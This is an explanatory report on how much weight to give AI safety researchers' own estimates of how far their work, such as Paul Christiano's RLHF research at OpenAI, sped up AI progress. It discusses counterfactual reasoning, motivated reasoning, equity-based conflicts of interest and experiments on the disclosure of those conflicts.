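# How far to trust AI safety researchers' judgments of how much their own work sped up AI

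## What is being judged, and the terms needed

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over it. Since the 2010s, many safety researchers have worked inside the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, where they can study those systems directly. But research that makes a model better at doing what people ask also makes it a better product. This can bring in customers and investment, and so speed up the development of the technology the researchers were worried about.

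Some of these researchers have since published their own estimates of how much they sped AI up, called self-assessments here. For example, Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI until early 2021, guessed that his work there brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Researchers usually know their own work better than any outsider does, but they often have shares, a career or a reputation that depends on the answer, and both facts affect how far to believe a self-assessment.

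### Safety work with commercial value

The standard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to specify that reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. A separate model, the reward model, learned to predict their answers, and the program learned to behave in ways the reward model predicted people would prefer. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The paper's introduction gives a safety reason for the work, the worry that AI systems will pursue objectives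 that differ from ours, and also mentions the prospect of using machine learning on many more tasks.

Five years later OpenAI's alignment team (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend) applied the method to GPT-3, the company's large language model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked the model's own answers. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, then used the reward model to train the final system, InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT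 made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

So the same training produced both a safety gain and a commercial gain. The two training stages for the largest InstructGPT took about 65 units of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF helped users more than making the model a hundred times larger, and that alignment was the better investment for their customers' tasks. They also had a safety reason to want the technique to be inexpensive and useful, since companies may not adopt a safety technique that makes their models worse. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default for developers who paid to use its language models. This was the first time the company had put its alignment research into a product.

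Whether RLHF made AI more capable depends on what one counts. OpenAI described the training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but users struggled to draw out, so RLHF added little capability if only new abilities count. A broader count would include its indirect effects, since RLHF helped turn a research model into a product people would pay for, and that revenue funded the next model.

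### The acceleration effect

The acceleration effect of a person's work is how much sooner, or how much faster, AI capabilities advanced because of it, compared with what would have happened without it. If AI reaches some level of ability on one date, and would have reached it on a later date had the person done something else, the effect is the gap between the dates:

acceleration effect = date without the work − date with the work

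The counterfactual is what would have happened without the work. It depends largely on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would soon have done the same thing. If a researcher publishes a technique in January that a rival team would have published in July, the technique arrived six months early. AI as a whole probably advanced by much less than six months, because it also depends on chips, data, money and many other techniques, and a delay in one of them doesn't necessarily hold up the rest.

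No one can observe how much a researcher's work sped up AI. A drug trial can compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not, but there is only one history of AI, and nobody can rerun it without that researcher. Records can show when other teams started similar work, but not what those teams would have done if the first result had never appeared.

An exchange in the comments on Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) shows how much room this leaves. Christiano and a critic, Oliver Habryka, were arguing about the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Habryka thought it had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka put total AI investment for the year at $200–500 billion, which makes the addition 2–5%. He then said he could probably agree. Yet Christiano guessed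 that without the release powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka assumed that the added money would speed up AI three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment, and he gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had set off a race between companies. Neither assumption is based on measurement. The two also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's effect to attribute to RLHF.

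Two informed people who roughly agreed about the money therefore reached estimates that differed several-fold, which leaves room for wishful thinking. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a 1990 review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, describes a finding that people are readier to rate themselves above average on vague traits than on clear-cut ones. The tendency shrinks when the experimenter defines the trait. The claim "I did not speed AI up much" is similarly vague until someone defines "AI" and "much".

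### Lying, and three things that are not lying

A self-assessment can be wrong because its author lies, believing the effect was large but writing that it was small. The other common explanations all assume the author is sincere.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered, usually unknowingly, towards a conclusion the reasoner wants to reach. Kunda argues that someone who wants a certain conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and accepts the conclusion only if the case holds up. Bias enters as they build the case, because they search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, combine these into new beliefs that support it further, and stop before reaching material that would have supported the opposite conclusion. They don't notice that the search was lopsided, so they keep what Kunda, borrowing a phrase, calls an "illusion of objectivity".

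A researcher who hopes to have done little harm might ask, "Would someone else have done this anyway?" The researcher might then remember the rival team with a similar idea and the colleague who called the whole thing obvious, but not the month when the project nearly died because no one else was willing to work on it. The resulting argument is one-sided, even though every memory in it is true. Kunda thinks the wish may affect only which question people ask, and the bias may then come from an ordinary habit, since people who test an idea tend to look for cases that fit it. She leaves open whether the wish has any further effect. She regards the evidence that motives bias conclusions as strong, but the evidence that they do so through a lopsided search of memory as mostly indirect.

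If she is right, facts limit how far a sincere person's estimate can drift, and it can drift further where facts are scarce, as they are with counterfactuals. A reasonable-sounding argument is also weak evidence that its author was impartial, because motivated reasoning produces such arguments too. Expertise doesn't prevent this. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, points out that motives can steer slow, careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that some researchers have found motivated reasoning in expert scientists. He also warns anyone who notices it only in people they disagree with.

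Self-serving bias is a tendency to judge facts, fairness, credit and blame in one's own favour, whatever the cause. Kunda reports considerable evidence that people take credit for their successes and, to a lesser extent, deny responsibility for their failures. They may do so because they want the flattering conclusion to be true, but critics in the 1970s pointed out that a person can also reach it simply because it fits what they already believed. For example, someone who has spent years among brilliant colleagues may sincerely think that any of them would have done the same work.

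Cognitive dissonance is discomfort at a clash between one's conduct and one's beliefs, which a person may ease by changing the beliefs. In the original theory, any contradiction between two beliefs could cause it. According to Kunda, later experiments narrowed the cause to freely choosing to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, which threatens a person's view of themselves as decent and sensible. A researcher who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and chose to join a company building it is in a similar position. Dissonance can make people want to believe something, and so lead to motivated reasoning, even when no money is involved.

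These distinctions affect what counts as evidence. Private messages that contradict a researcher's public account can expose a lie. Motivated reasoning won't produce such a contradiction, because the researcher believes the public account. Proof that a researcher is sincere therefore rules out only lying.

### Shares, vesting and conflicts of interest

Young technology companies pay many of their employees partly in equity, which is part-ownership of the company. If an employee owns one ten-thousandth of a company worth $1 billion, that share is worth $100,000. If the company's value rises to $100 billion and the employee still owns the same fraction, the share is worth $10 million. While the company is private, the employee often cannot sell freely and has to wait until it arranges a sale or lists on a stock exchange. Until then, the value of the share rises or falls with the company's prospects.

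Equity usually vests, which means employees can keep it only after they have stayed long enough. It commonly vests over four years, with nothing vesting in the first twelve months, so someone who leaves after two years would keep half the grant and lose the rest. Vesting gives an employee with doubts a reason to put off acting on them, and vested equity gives a former employee a continuing financial interest in the company's success.

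A stake is anything the author stands to gain or lose from the conclusion, such as equity, a job, a reputation, friendships or self-image. Critics and people who have left have stakes too. A person who gave up unvested shares in protest would be unhappy to learn that the work was harmless, and a critic who has warned for years that safety researchers speed up AI has a reputation that depends on the warning being right.

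A conflict of interest is a position in which a personal stake could affect a judgment that others rely on. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties has a conflict of interest even if the ruling is fair, so saying that someone has one does not accuse them of misconduct. According to Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, a summary of research for people who design company rules, much of the problem comes from unintended bias rather than corruption. People who gain by recommending something are more likely to recommend it, and may believe they have been objective.

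### Testimony and argument

Throughout this report, a person's stake in a question is treated as a reason to give their testimony less weight, but not as proof that the testimony is false. Treating it as proof is a fallacy called the appeal to motive. People who commit it usually show only that a motive could exist, then assume that it distorted the testimony.

The reason is easiest to see with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher with no stake would report a small acceleration effect 90% of the time if the effect was small and 30% of the time if it was large. The ratio is 3, so the report is decent evidence that the effect was small. If a stake raises the second figure to 60%, the ratio falls to 1.5. If the researcher would say "small" whatever the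 truth, the ratio is 1, its lowest value here. The report then leaves the reader with whatever they believed before, and gives them no grounds for thinking that the effect was large. The conflict-of-interest discount is the share of a finding's evidential value that is lost in this way. An admission against interest, a statement that would harm its author's interests if believed, can gain weight from the same stake, because the author had a reason to leave it out.

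All this applies to testimony, where the reader has to take someone's word. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* opens with a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks and give no reasons. A listener is right to believe the geologist more. But when speakers give their full argument, the listener can judge it directly, and knowing who is speaking adds little.

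Most self-assessments mix testimony with arguments that readers can check and should judge on their merits. Anyone can work out from the published figures that InstructGPT's extra training took under 2% of the computing that went into GPT-3, and the authors' shares have no bearing on that calculation. Readers can partly check the claim that other laboratories were close to the same result by looking at what those laboratories published and when. Without documents, the claim that nobody inside the company expected the work to matter commercially is testimony, and the discount applies to it in full.

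A reader can disregard an author's stake, however, only when the reader has all the relevant arguments, and according to Kunda, a motivated author presents only some of them. Each argument presented may be sound while one that would damage the author's case is missing. An author's stake therefore remains a reason to look for what has been left out, even when everything the author says is correct.

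To judge a researcher's self-assessment, we first work out exactly what they claim, and then what they stand to gain or lose by claiming it. Research on bias suggests how large an honest error to expect. Next, we test the account against the counterfactual argument, the downsides the researcher admits, and the predictions and records that could prove it wrong. Only then can we put a number on how much to discount it.

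## Working out what the researcher claims

A researcher who writes "my work did not speed AI up much" has given readers nothing to check, because "not much" could mean an hour or a year. A claim about an acceleration effect needs five parts before anyone can test it:

- a quantity: how large the effect was, preferably as a range
- a unit: days until powerful AI arrives, for example, or a percentage increase in the speed of progress, or dollars of extra investment
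- a period: when the researcher did the work, and for how long afterwards its effects count
- a counterfactual: which work the researcher imagines not doing, and what would have happened instead
- a moral valuation: how bad the acceleration was, if it was bad at all, and whether the work did enough good to make up for it

Researchers easily conflate how much their work sped up AI with how bad that was. "I did little harm" may mean that the work barely sped up AI, or that speeding up AI does little damage. If the work turned out to have sped up AI a lot, the researcher would have to retract the first claim but not the second.

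### Christiano's estimate

Few safety researchers have put a number on how much their own work sped up AI. Christiano did, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and his estimate is unusually detailed. He published the post in late January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and two years after he left the company. The original text contains no figure for his own effect, but in it he argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since simpler methods worked nearly as well. He also argued that safety research usually accounts for a small part of AI progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed AI up.

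Readers interpreted Christiano's post very differently. Habryka was confused that anyone could write this just after ChatGPT's success. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, admired the post's integrity but thought Christiano was "only partially facing up" to how much his work would hasten superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Christiano later added a footnote to clarify what he meant, in which he mentions both readings. Nielsen's essay came out in September 2023, so the footnote probably dates from that autumn or later.

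The footnote covers Christiano's work on RLHF and early language model training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He guessed that this work put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top 10, and that it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called these wild guesses and said there was room for debate in either direction.

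The percentage and the days can be compared. If someone makes a field move faster by a fraction *s* for *T* days, the field gains *s* × *T* days. The four years from 2017 to 2020 contain 1,461 days. Taking "a few tenths of a percent" as 0.2–0.4%:

0.002 × 1,461 ≈ 3 days

0.004 × 1,461 ≈ 6 days

So the two figures agree, but this supports the estimate only slightly, because Christiano may have worked out one from the other.

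The ranking can't be converted into days. The fiftieth most important person in a field might have sped it up by an hour or by a month, depending on how much of the progress came from the people at the top. But the ranking does make the claim sound less modest, since many thousands of people work on AI. Christiano wrote in the footnote that this was in some sense a big acceleration, and that it would be wrong to dismiss it as "not that important", which is nearly the wording of the sentence he attached the footnote to. Quoting only the January text is therefore misleading about what he went on to say.

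### The period, the counterfactual and the valuation

The period Christiano's estimates cover is not entirely clear. His percentage applies to progress during 2017–2020. OpenAI made InstructGPT its default in January 2022 and released ChatGPT that November, so the percentage cannot include the effects of either product. His figure in days has no cut-off, so it should include all the effects of his work until powerful AI arrives, yet it is no larger than the percentage alone would produce. Either Christiano thought the later commercial effects of his work were close to zero, or he left them out.

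His comments under the post suggest that he thought they were small. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. If he was wrong about that, the estimate could change a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that his work made AI progress 0.3% faster from the start of 2017 until the start of 2040. The gain would be about 25 days, compared with about four if the extra speed lasted only until the end of 2020.

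Christiano considers what would have happened without his own contribution, not without RLHF as a whole. Other people at OpenAI did much of the work. According to Christiano's post, Geoffrey Irving joined in mid-2017, more strongly convinced that the method should be applied to language models. Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models the next year. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and Ryan Lowe eventually led the effort to turn the results into a product. Christiano does not say what he would have done instead of working on RLHF or how long his colleagues would have taken without him, and readers need both to know what "a few days" compares.

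Christiano judges that a week's acceleration of "a ChatGPT-style wakeup", the moment when people notice how capable AI has become, did no major harm and may even have been good. He says few people were working to reduce the risks of AI in 2018, so losing a week of their work mattered little. His estimate of a week is for the wakeup, and his separate estimate of a "few days" is for the arrival of powerful AI.

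Christiano gave a fuller assessment in October 2023, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He said that slower AI development would be quite good on balance. He thought the attention ChatGPT brought to AI was probably bad overall, but much less bad than a general speed-up, because the world had begun to prepare. He also thought that if AI development slowed by a year at that point, the field would later make up half of the lost year, or perhaps two-thirds, because people would pick up the easy improvements more quickly.

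The same reasoning should apply to acceleration. Work that puts the field nine days ahead today might make powerful AI arrive only three to four and a half days sooner, because some of the easy improvements would be used up. Christiano does not say whether his "few days" already includes this correction, which by his own figures could change the estimate by a factor of two or three.

### Effects that do not show up in days

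Even a correct estimate of how many days a researcher's work sped up AI can leave out much of what matters. Nielsen argues that practical safety techniques make AI more attractive to customers, more profitable for investors and more acceptable to governments. He compares ChatGPT with Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that people could easily get to do terrible things. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he thinks, newspapers would still have been mentioning AI only briefly, on their inside pages.

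Part of this effect can be counted in days of speedup, since investment pays for chips and researchers, but part of it can't. A successful product can draw new companies into the field, and powerful AI might then arrive on nearly the same date but with more companies racing to build it. Each company would have less reason to delay a system for more safety tests.

Christiano suggested to Habryka that new people entering the field might matter more than the date. Habryka replied that, besides the lost time, he worried most about how many companies ChatGPT would bring in. He expected regulation to be much harder with both Microsoft and Google committed to AI, and he thought both were less careful than the laboratories then in the lead. A reader who accepts "a few days" may still not know whether the work helped to start a race.

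Nielsen's criticism is as hard to assess as a vague self-assessment. He writes that Christiano's work will "considerably hasten" superintelligence, but does not say by how much or compared with what alternative. Christiano could agree because a few days is considerable for one person, and nobody could tell whether the two men still disagreed. Nielsen also judges practical safety work less harshly than the phrase suggests. He does not exactly oppose it, and describes himself as torn because humanity may be unable to build safe systems without it.

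### One person's work and one product's release

Christiano and Habryka had already argued about numbers in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Those numbers are easy to confuse with the ones in the footnote, but they concern a different question.

| Whose estimate | What the estimate imagines away | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, in the footnote | his own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | perhaps a few days |
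| Christiano, in the comments | the release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka, in the comments | the release of ChatGPT | about 8–16 weeks |

Estimating the effect of ChatGPT's release means imagining that OpenAI already had RLHF and a strong language model but did not launch ChatGPT. Estimating Christiano's own effect means imagining that he did something else from 2017 onwards and left his colleagues to develop RLHF without him. Because these are different comparisons, the fact that Habryka's 8–16 weeks is nearly twenty times as long as 3–6 days does not mean that Christiano understated his own effect by a factor of twenty.

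Getting from the release to the person takes two more numbers:

one person's effect through ChatGPT = effect of the release × RLHF's share of that effect × the person's share of RLHF

Habryka put the effect of the release at 56–112 days. He also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which leaves at least 28–56 days. Neither man estimated Christiano's share of RLHF. If it was a tenth, for example, the result is about 3–6 days, the same as Christiano's own estimate, but if it was half, the result is 14–28 days. So Habryka's numbers can't show that the footnote is wrong without an estimate of Christiano's share.

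This calculation covers only Christiano's effect through ChatGPT. RLHF also went into other products, and the footnote includes his part in training early language models. He thought that helping to train language models counted against safety researchers more than RLHF did. His total effect could therefore be larger.

The word "share" is also misleading, because counterfactual effects do not have to add up to the whole. One commenter gave the example of a company with two founders, neither of whom would have started it without the other. The company would not exist if either founder were missing, so each has a counterfactual effect equal to the whole company, and the two effects add up to twice what exists. If instead either founder would have started the same company alone, each could truthfully report having made almost no difference. In the same way, a hundred safety researchers could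 each accurately estimate that their own work had almost no effect, even if their combined work sped AI up a great deal.

Christiano had objected that Habryka's figures could not add up. If ChatGPT was worth $10 billion of investment, then OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, GPT-3 and many other causes must each be worth a great deal too, and together they would explain far more variation in investment than there was. He later took back part of this objection. The total variance from independent causes is the sum of the squares of their sizes. Suppose that AI investment typically differs from its expected level by $100 billion. A hundred independent causes, each worth $10 billion up or down, would account for all of that, because 100 × 10² = 100². So the existence of many other causes does not rule out a $10 billion effect for one product.

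### Why the two estimates of ChatGPT's effect differ

Habryka named the $10 billion first and only later checked whether it was plausible. He guessed that all AI investment in 2023 came to $200–500 billion, and thought the total could vary by about half from year to year. He attributed half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, to how well products did. For the $10 billion to be right, ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of the variation due to products, which seemed about right to him for the most successful AI product to date. Every step is a guess, but because he wrote the steps down, a reader can change one and see how the result changes.

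The two men roughly agreed about the money but disagreed about how to convert it into time saved. Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. His estimate of 1–4 weeks for the whole ChatGPT release also includes effects other than investment.

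Habryka used a multiplier of three to five because he believed that more of ChatGPT's money would go directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks, which accounts for a large part of the gap between their estimates. Habryka's allowance for a race between companies helps to explain the rest.

Little evidence supports the multiplier. Habryka said he had in the past "randomly guessed" that work on AI applications speeds up AGI ten times less per dollar than direct research on it, and that he was hugely uncertain about the number. Christiano's conversion from investment to weeks isn't based on data either, and he said he had not thought much about his estimate of 1–4 weeks.

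They also disagreed about replaceability. Christiano thought ChatGPT made such an impression because people had not noticed how good language models had become, and that another release would soon have shown them, probably GPT-4, which OpenAI launched less than four months later. On this view, ChatGPT mostly brought investment forward, and its effect depends on how much money it moved and by how long. If investors would have committed the same $10 billion four months later anyway, the effect is much smaller than if they would never have committed it. Habryka treated the money as investment that would not have happened otherwise.

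Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about whether others would have developed RLHF without Christiano. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built its own RLHF system, and that it had many of the same people. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. The answer matters a great deal for Christiano's personal effect, but not for the effect of the release.

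Habryka and Christiano disagreed about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it gave OpenAI the control it needed to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things. Christiano gave more weight to the free and simple chat interface, and to improvements in the underlying model since GPT-3. He thought there was only a modest difference in quality between two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, though OpenAI had used RLHF only on the later one.

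What that comparison shows depends on what counts as RLHF. As other commenters explained, OpenAI seems to have trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers from its models that human reviewers had rated highest. The comparison gives some idea of what RLHF added if the term covers only the method with a separate reward model. But if it covers any training on people's ratings, both models had it, and we can learn little from the comparison about how OpenAI would have managed without it.

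Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, sides with Habryka in *What just happened?* (2026). Ngo cites the contractors' preference for the small InstructGPT model over the far larger GPT-3, and assumes that this GPT-3 had been trained to imitate good answers. But the main comparison was with the original GPT-3, which had no such training. It shows that imitation and RLHF together helped a great deal, but not how much of the improvement was due to RLHF. The behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was apparently trained without RLHF, may be better evidence of RLHF's contribution. No comparable evidence exists for the harm done per dollar.

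### Claims too vague to test

Most safety researchers who have influenced the field have published much less than Christiano. Ngo finds Christiano's post very defensive but gives him some credit for writing it, and says almost none of the others have written anything similar. According to Ngo, the closest Irving has come is a short statement about why he joined the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Irving is an important case because he helped bring RLHF to language models at OpenAI and then led the development of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot also trained with RLHF.

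In the passage that Ngo quotes, Irving grants that safety work in AI laboratories speeds up AI as well as making it safer. He had hoped that the benefits would outweigh the risks, and he thinks the arguments for this are correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He is describing laboratory safety work in general, not his own. He gives the direction of the effect and part of a moral judgment, but he doesn't say how large the speedup is, what period it covers, or what would have happened without the work. His claim is consistent with a speedup of one day or of two years.

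The passage is evidence that Irving, who did this work at two leading laboratories, believes that it speeds AI up. It is not evidence about whether his own effect was small or large. He was explaining a change of job and had no obligation to estimate that.

Christiano has been just as loose when speaking. He told Patel that alignment work reduces the risk of an AI takeover significantly "before you speed up AI by a year or whatever". He was talking about the trade-off for alignment work in general, and "or whatever" suggests he was not offering the year as an estimate. Out of context, the remark could be mistaken for an admission that he had sped AI up by a year, which is at least sixty times the figure in the footnote. He gave no figure for the reduction in risk either, so we can't tell from the remark whether the trade was a good one.

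## Establishing what the researcher stands to gain or lose

Once we know what a researcher claims, we can work out what they would gain or lose if people believed it. The relevant stakes are the ones they had when they wrote it. Christiano did his RLHF work as an OpenAI employee, wrote about it in 2023 as the head of a nonprofit, and in 2026 joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. The board seat could influence anything he says about the company now, but it can't have influenced what he wrote in 2023 unless he was already hoping for something like it.

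### Which way each stake pushes

The most obvious stake is shares in an AI company. Suppose an employee owns $2 million of vested shares and writes that her work brought powerful AI forward by a year. Writing this won't lower the share price. But the shares have made her rich, and she would like to think that the company is good for the world. If she worries about AI, believing that is harder when her work sped AI up a lot. So the shares give her a reason to prefer a low estimate, more to ease her conscience than to protect the share price.

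A different audience can reverse the incentive. If the same employee were raising money for her own company, she would want investors to hear that she had moved the field forward by a year. If she said this to colleagues who think AI could kill everyone, she would be admitting to harm. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it credited him with "foundational work" on RLHF. Christiano himself, writing for people worried about AI, had argued that RLHF was not that important to the bottom line. Both descriptions may be true, since someone else might soon have done the same work, but each suits its readers.

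| Stake | What to find out | When it favours a low estimate | When it favours a high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vested equity | which companies, how much, whether the author has sold it | the author fears AI and has profited from it | the author wants investors to value the work |
| Unvested equity | the next vesting date, and what leaving now would cost | the author needs to justify staying | the company rewards commercial results |
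| A spouse's equity | the same as for the author's own | the household has profited from AI | the spouse is raising money for a company |
| Salary and future jobs | who pays the author now, and who might hire them next | the employer is a safety charity | the employer sells AI |
| Standing among peers | whose respect the author wants | peers blame people who sped AI up | peers admire influential work |
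| Self-image | how the author has described the purpose of the work | the author wants to have been careful | the author wants to have been a pioneer, or has publicly repented |

Researchers who have sold their shares still have a stake in the answer. They no longer care about the price, but they still have the money and want to believe they earned it harmlessly. Their self-image and standing can also remain at stake for decades after the sale.

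### What Christiano had at stake

When Christiano published his post on RLHF, he was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded. It is unclear whether he still owned OpenAI equity. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement describes his past and present roles in some detail but does not mention shareholdings.

Learning whether he held equity would change how strong his reasons were for wanting a low estimate, but probably not which way his interests leaned overall. Equity would have given him a financial reason to want a low estimate. Even without it, most of his other stakes favoured one, because his colleagues, his likely funders and many of his friends thought that speeding up AI was dangerous, and he had spent his career trying to prevent harm from AI. He also had a weaker reason to want a high estimate, since RLHF is a large part of his scientific reputation. He did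 at least rank himself among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, which someone who only wanted to look harmless would not have done.

Since September 2026 he has sat on the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI, and he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The Foundation owns a large stake in the company, so the charity he helps run gets richer when OpenAI does, whatever he owns personally. He also advises a US government body that tests AI models, and has agreed to stay out of all its model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

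A board member might find it awkward to say that the company's early work did harm. But the OpenAI Foundation says it chose Christiano partly for being an independent voice, and he would lose that reputation if he began defending the company. So far he has not defended it much. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Two months later, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he said that AI laboratories should stop their work on better algorithms "right now". These statements suggest that joining the board has not stopped him from speaking openly about the future, but we can't infer from them how he would now judge his own past work.

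### Carlsmith and Karnofsky

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. He published a long account of his reasons. He thought the AI that companies like Anthropic were building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, but that Anthropic probably did more good than harm. He disclosed that he would receive Anthropic equity and already owned shares in other companies whose value depends on AI. He said he would arrange his life so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares fall.

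Adam Scholl, who had proposed that AI companies stop giving equity to people who judge risk, asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting equity in Anthropic. Carlsmith agreed that it created a real conflict of interest. If Anthropic ever ought to drop out of the race to build powerful AI, employees who argued for this could lose a lot of money. But he said the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted to be able to donate, help his family, perhaps have children, fund his own projects and choose his next job freely. He decided to accept the equity for now, if he stayed long enough for it to vest, and to reconsider if his influence at the company grew. He added that refusing equity would not remove the problem, because an employee may also hesitate to risk a cash salary.

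Carlsmith's list of reasons is unusually full, and more believable because it includes selfish ones. But he gave no amounts, so a reader can't tell whether the equity would make him comfortable or extremely rich.

Carlsmith thought that parts of the AI safety community had been too strict about safety work that might also speed up AI, although he saw arguments on both sides. He wrote this when he was about to join Anthropic, where people do such work, which is a reason to be careful with it. But he had published many of his views on AI before he had any stake in the company, so readers can compare what he writes now with what he wrote then.

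Another Anthropic employee in the discussion said that equity had almost no effect on their decisions, and that they had never noticed it influencing them when they argued for something that would cost the company money. This is weak evidence because, as another commenter pointed out, people don't usually notice motivated reasoning. The employee's list of other pressures may be more useful, since an outsider who looked only at shareholdings would miss them. It included their social circle, a stable and prestigious job, the appeal of being in on secrets, and the fear of hurting people's feelings or saying something wrong.

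In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was about to start working on safety standards for AI companies. His wife, Daniela Amodei, owned equity in Anthropic, where she is president and a co-founder, and in OpenAI, where she used to work. Karnofsky said that she had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, though not in a legally binding way, and had not pledged any of her OpenAI equity. He often opened meetings by mentioning this conflict of interest, and he thought he might have to limit himself to giving advice or give up working on standards altogether.

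These holdings could push Karnofsky's view of standards either way. Weak standards would save Anthropic money, but strict ones could help it if its competitors found them harder to meet. The holdings' likely effect on his view of acceleration is clearer. Open Philanthropy had recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in a deal that also gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. If he estimated how much that grant sped up AI, a low figure would make his record look better and give his household less to feel guilty about.

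### Whether disclosure makes the account better

Carlsmith and Karnofsky both told their readers about their conflicts of interest. Experiments suggest that advice can get worse after such a disclosure, though it is natural to trust the adviser more.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain describes an experiment he ran with George Loewenstein and Don Moore, published in 2005. They divided 147 students into advisers and guessers. Guessers saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned up to $5 for accurately guessing how much money it held. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggestion for a guesser. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was too high, and for half of this group, the guesser saw a note in large bold type disclosing this.

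| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, guesser not told | Adviser paid for high guesses, guesser told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated by more than twice as much when their conflict of interest was disclosed. Cain suggests that advisers may feel exaggerating is fair once they have warned the other person, which he calls moral licensing. He also suggests that they may expect the guesser to discount their advice, and exaggerate further to make up for it. Guessers who knew about the conflict did discount the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had gone up by $4.

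Students in the study tended to undervalue the jars even when nobody had a reason to mislead them, so some of the inflated advice happened to be close to the truth. This weakness is only partly visible in the study's table. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the average guess after disclosure was only two cents off, because guesses that were much too high and much too low cancelled out. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four local houses, which people could judge better. Advisers suggested about $204,000 on average when they were paid for accuracy, $236,000 when they had a hidden conflict, and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. A later replication with house prices also found that advisers exaggerated more after disclosing, but it found little sign that the people they advised became less accurate.

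Disclosure can help when advisers are able to avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, paid advisers to help someone guess the number of filled dots in a large grid. When the advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure backfired again: they overstated the number by 92 dots on average if they had to disclose, and by 29 if they did not. But when advisers could choose how they were paid, 63% accepted the conflict if it would stay secret and only 33% if they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the share of people who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

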